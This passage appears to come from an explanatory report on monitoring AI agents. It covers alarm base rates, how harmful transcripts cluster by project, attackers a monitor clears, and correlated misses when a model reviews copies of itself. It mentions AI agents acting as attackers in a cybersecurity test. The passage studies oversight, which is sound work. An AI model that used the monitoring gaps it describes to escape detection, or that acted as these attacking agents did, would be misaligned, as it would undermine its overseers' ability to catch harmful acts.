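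Clustering can also make the acts easier to find. Suppose all 100 harmful transcripts in the earlier example come from one group of 1,000 agents working on the same project. In that group, the monitor raises 95 true alarms and 9 false ones, while a harmless group of the same size would raise about 10 alarms. True alarms are still under 1 percent of the overall total, but an analyst who counts alarms by project will notice the group. A harmless change, such as a new set of tools, can also cause a burst of alarms, as the tests with hidden tool names suggest. Reading three flagged transcripts would nearly always distinguish the two cases, since about nine in ten of the flagged transcripts in the bad group are harmful.

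Once a cluster has started, missed attackers become a greater danger than false alarms. Applied to the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, the same monitor would flag about 665 of the 700 attackers and only 5 of the 500 others. But about 35 attackers would be among the 530 agents it cleared, or 1 in 15. Stopping all of the agents would be safer than trusting the ones it cleared, and it would not wrong anyone as suspending 1,200 employees would. When AISI's security team raised its alert, the institute ended every run, not only the suspicious one.

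Misses can cluster as well. A monitor with 95 percent sensitivity might miss about 5 acts in every group of 100, or it might catch every act in 19 of 20 such groups and none in the other. In the first case the developer would almost certainly learn of every group, and in the second it would miss one group in 20 entirely.

A second monitor helps only if it misses different cases from the first. METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, though they called these agents often unreliable. OpenAI had used the same model for some of the agents in the cybersecurity test. METR attributed the reviewing agents' misses mostly to the complexity of what they had to follow. But when a model reviews copies of itself, a weakness in the shared weights can affect both the act and the review, so the review is weaker evidence than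 an independent second test would be.
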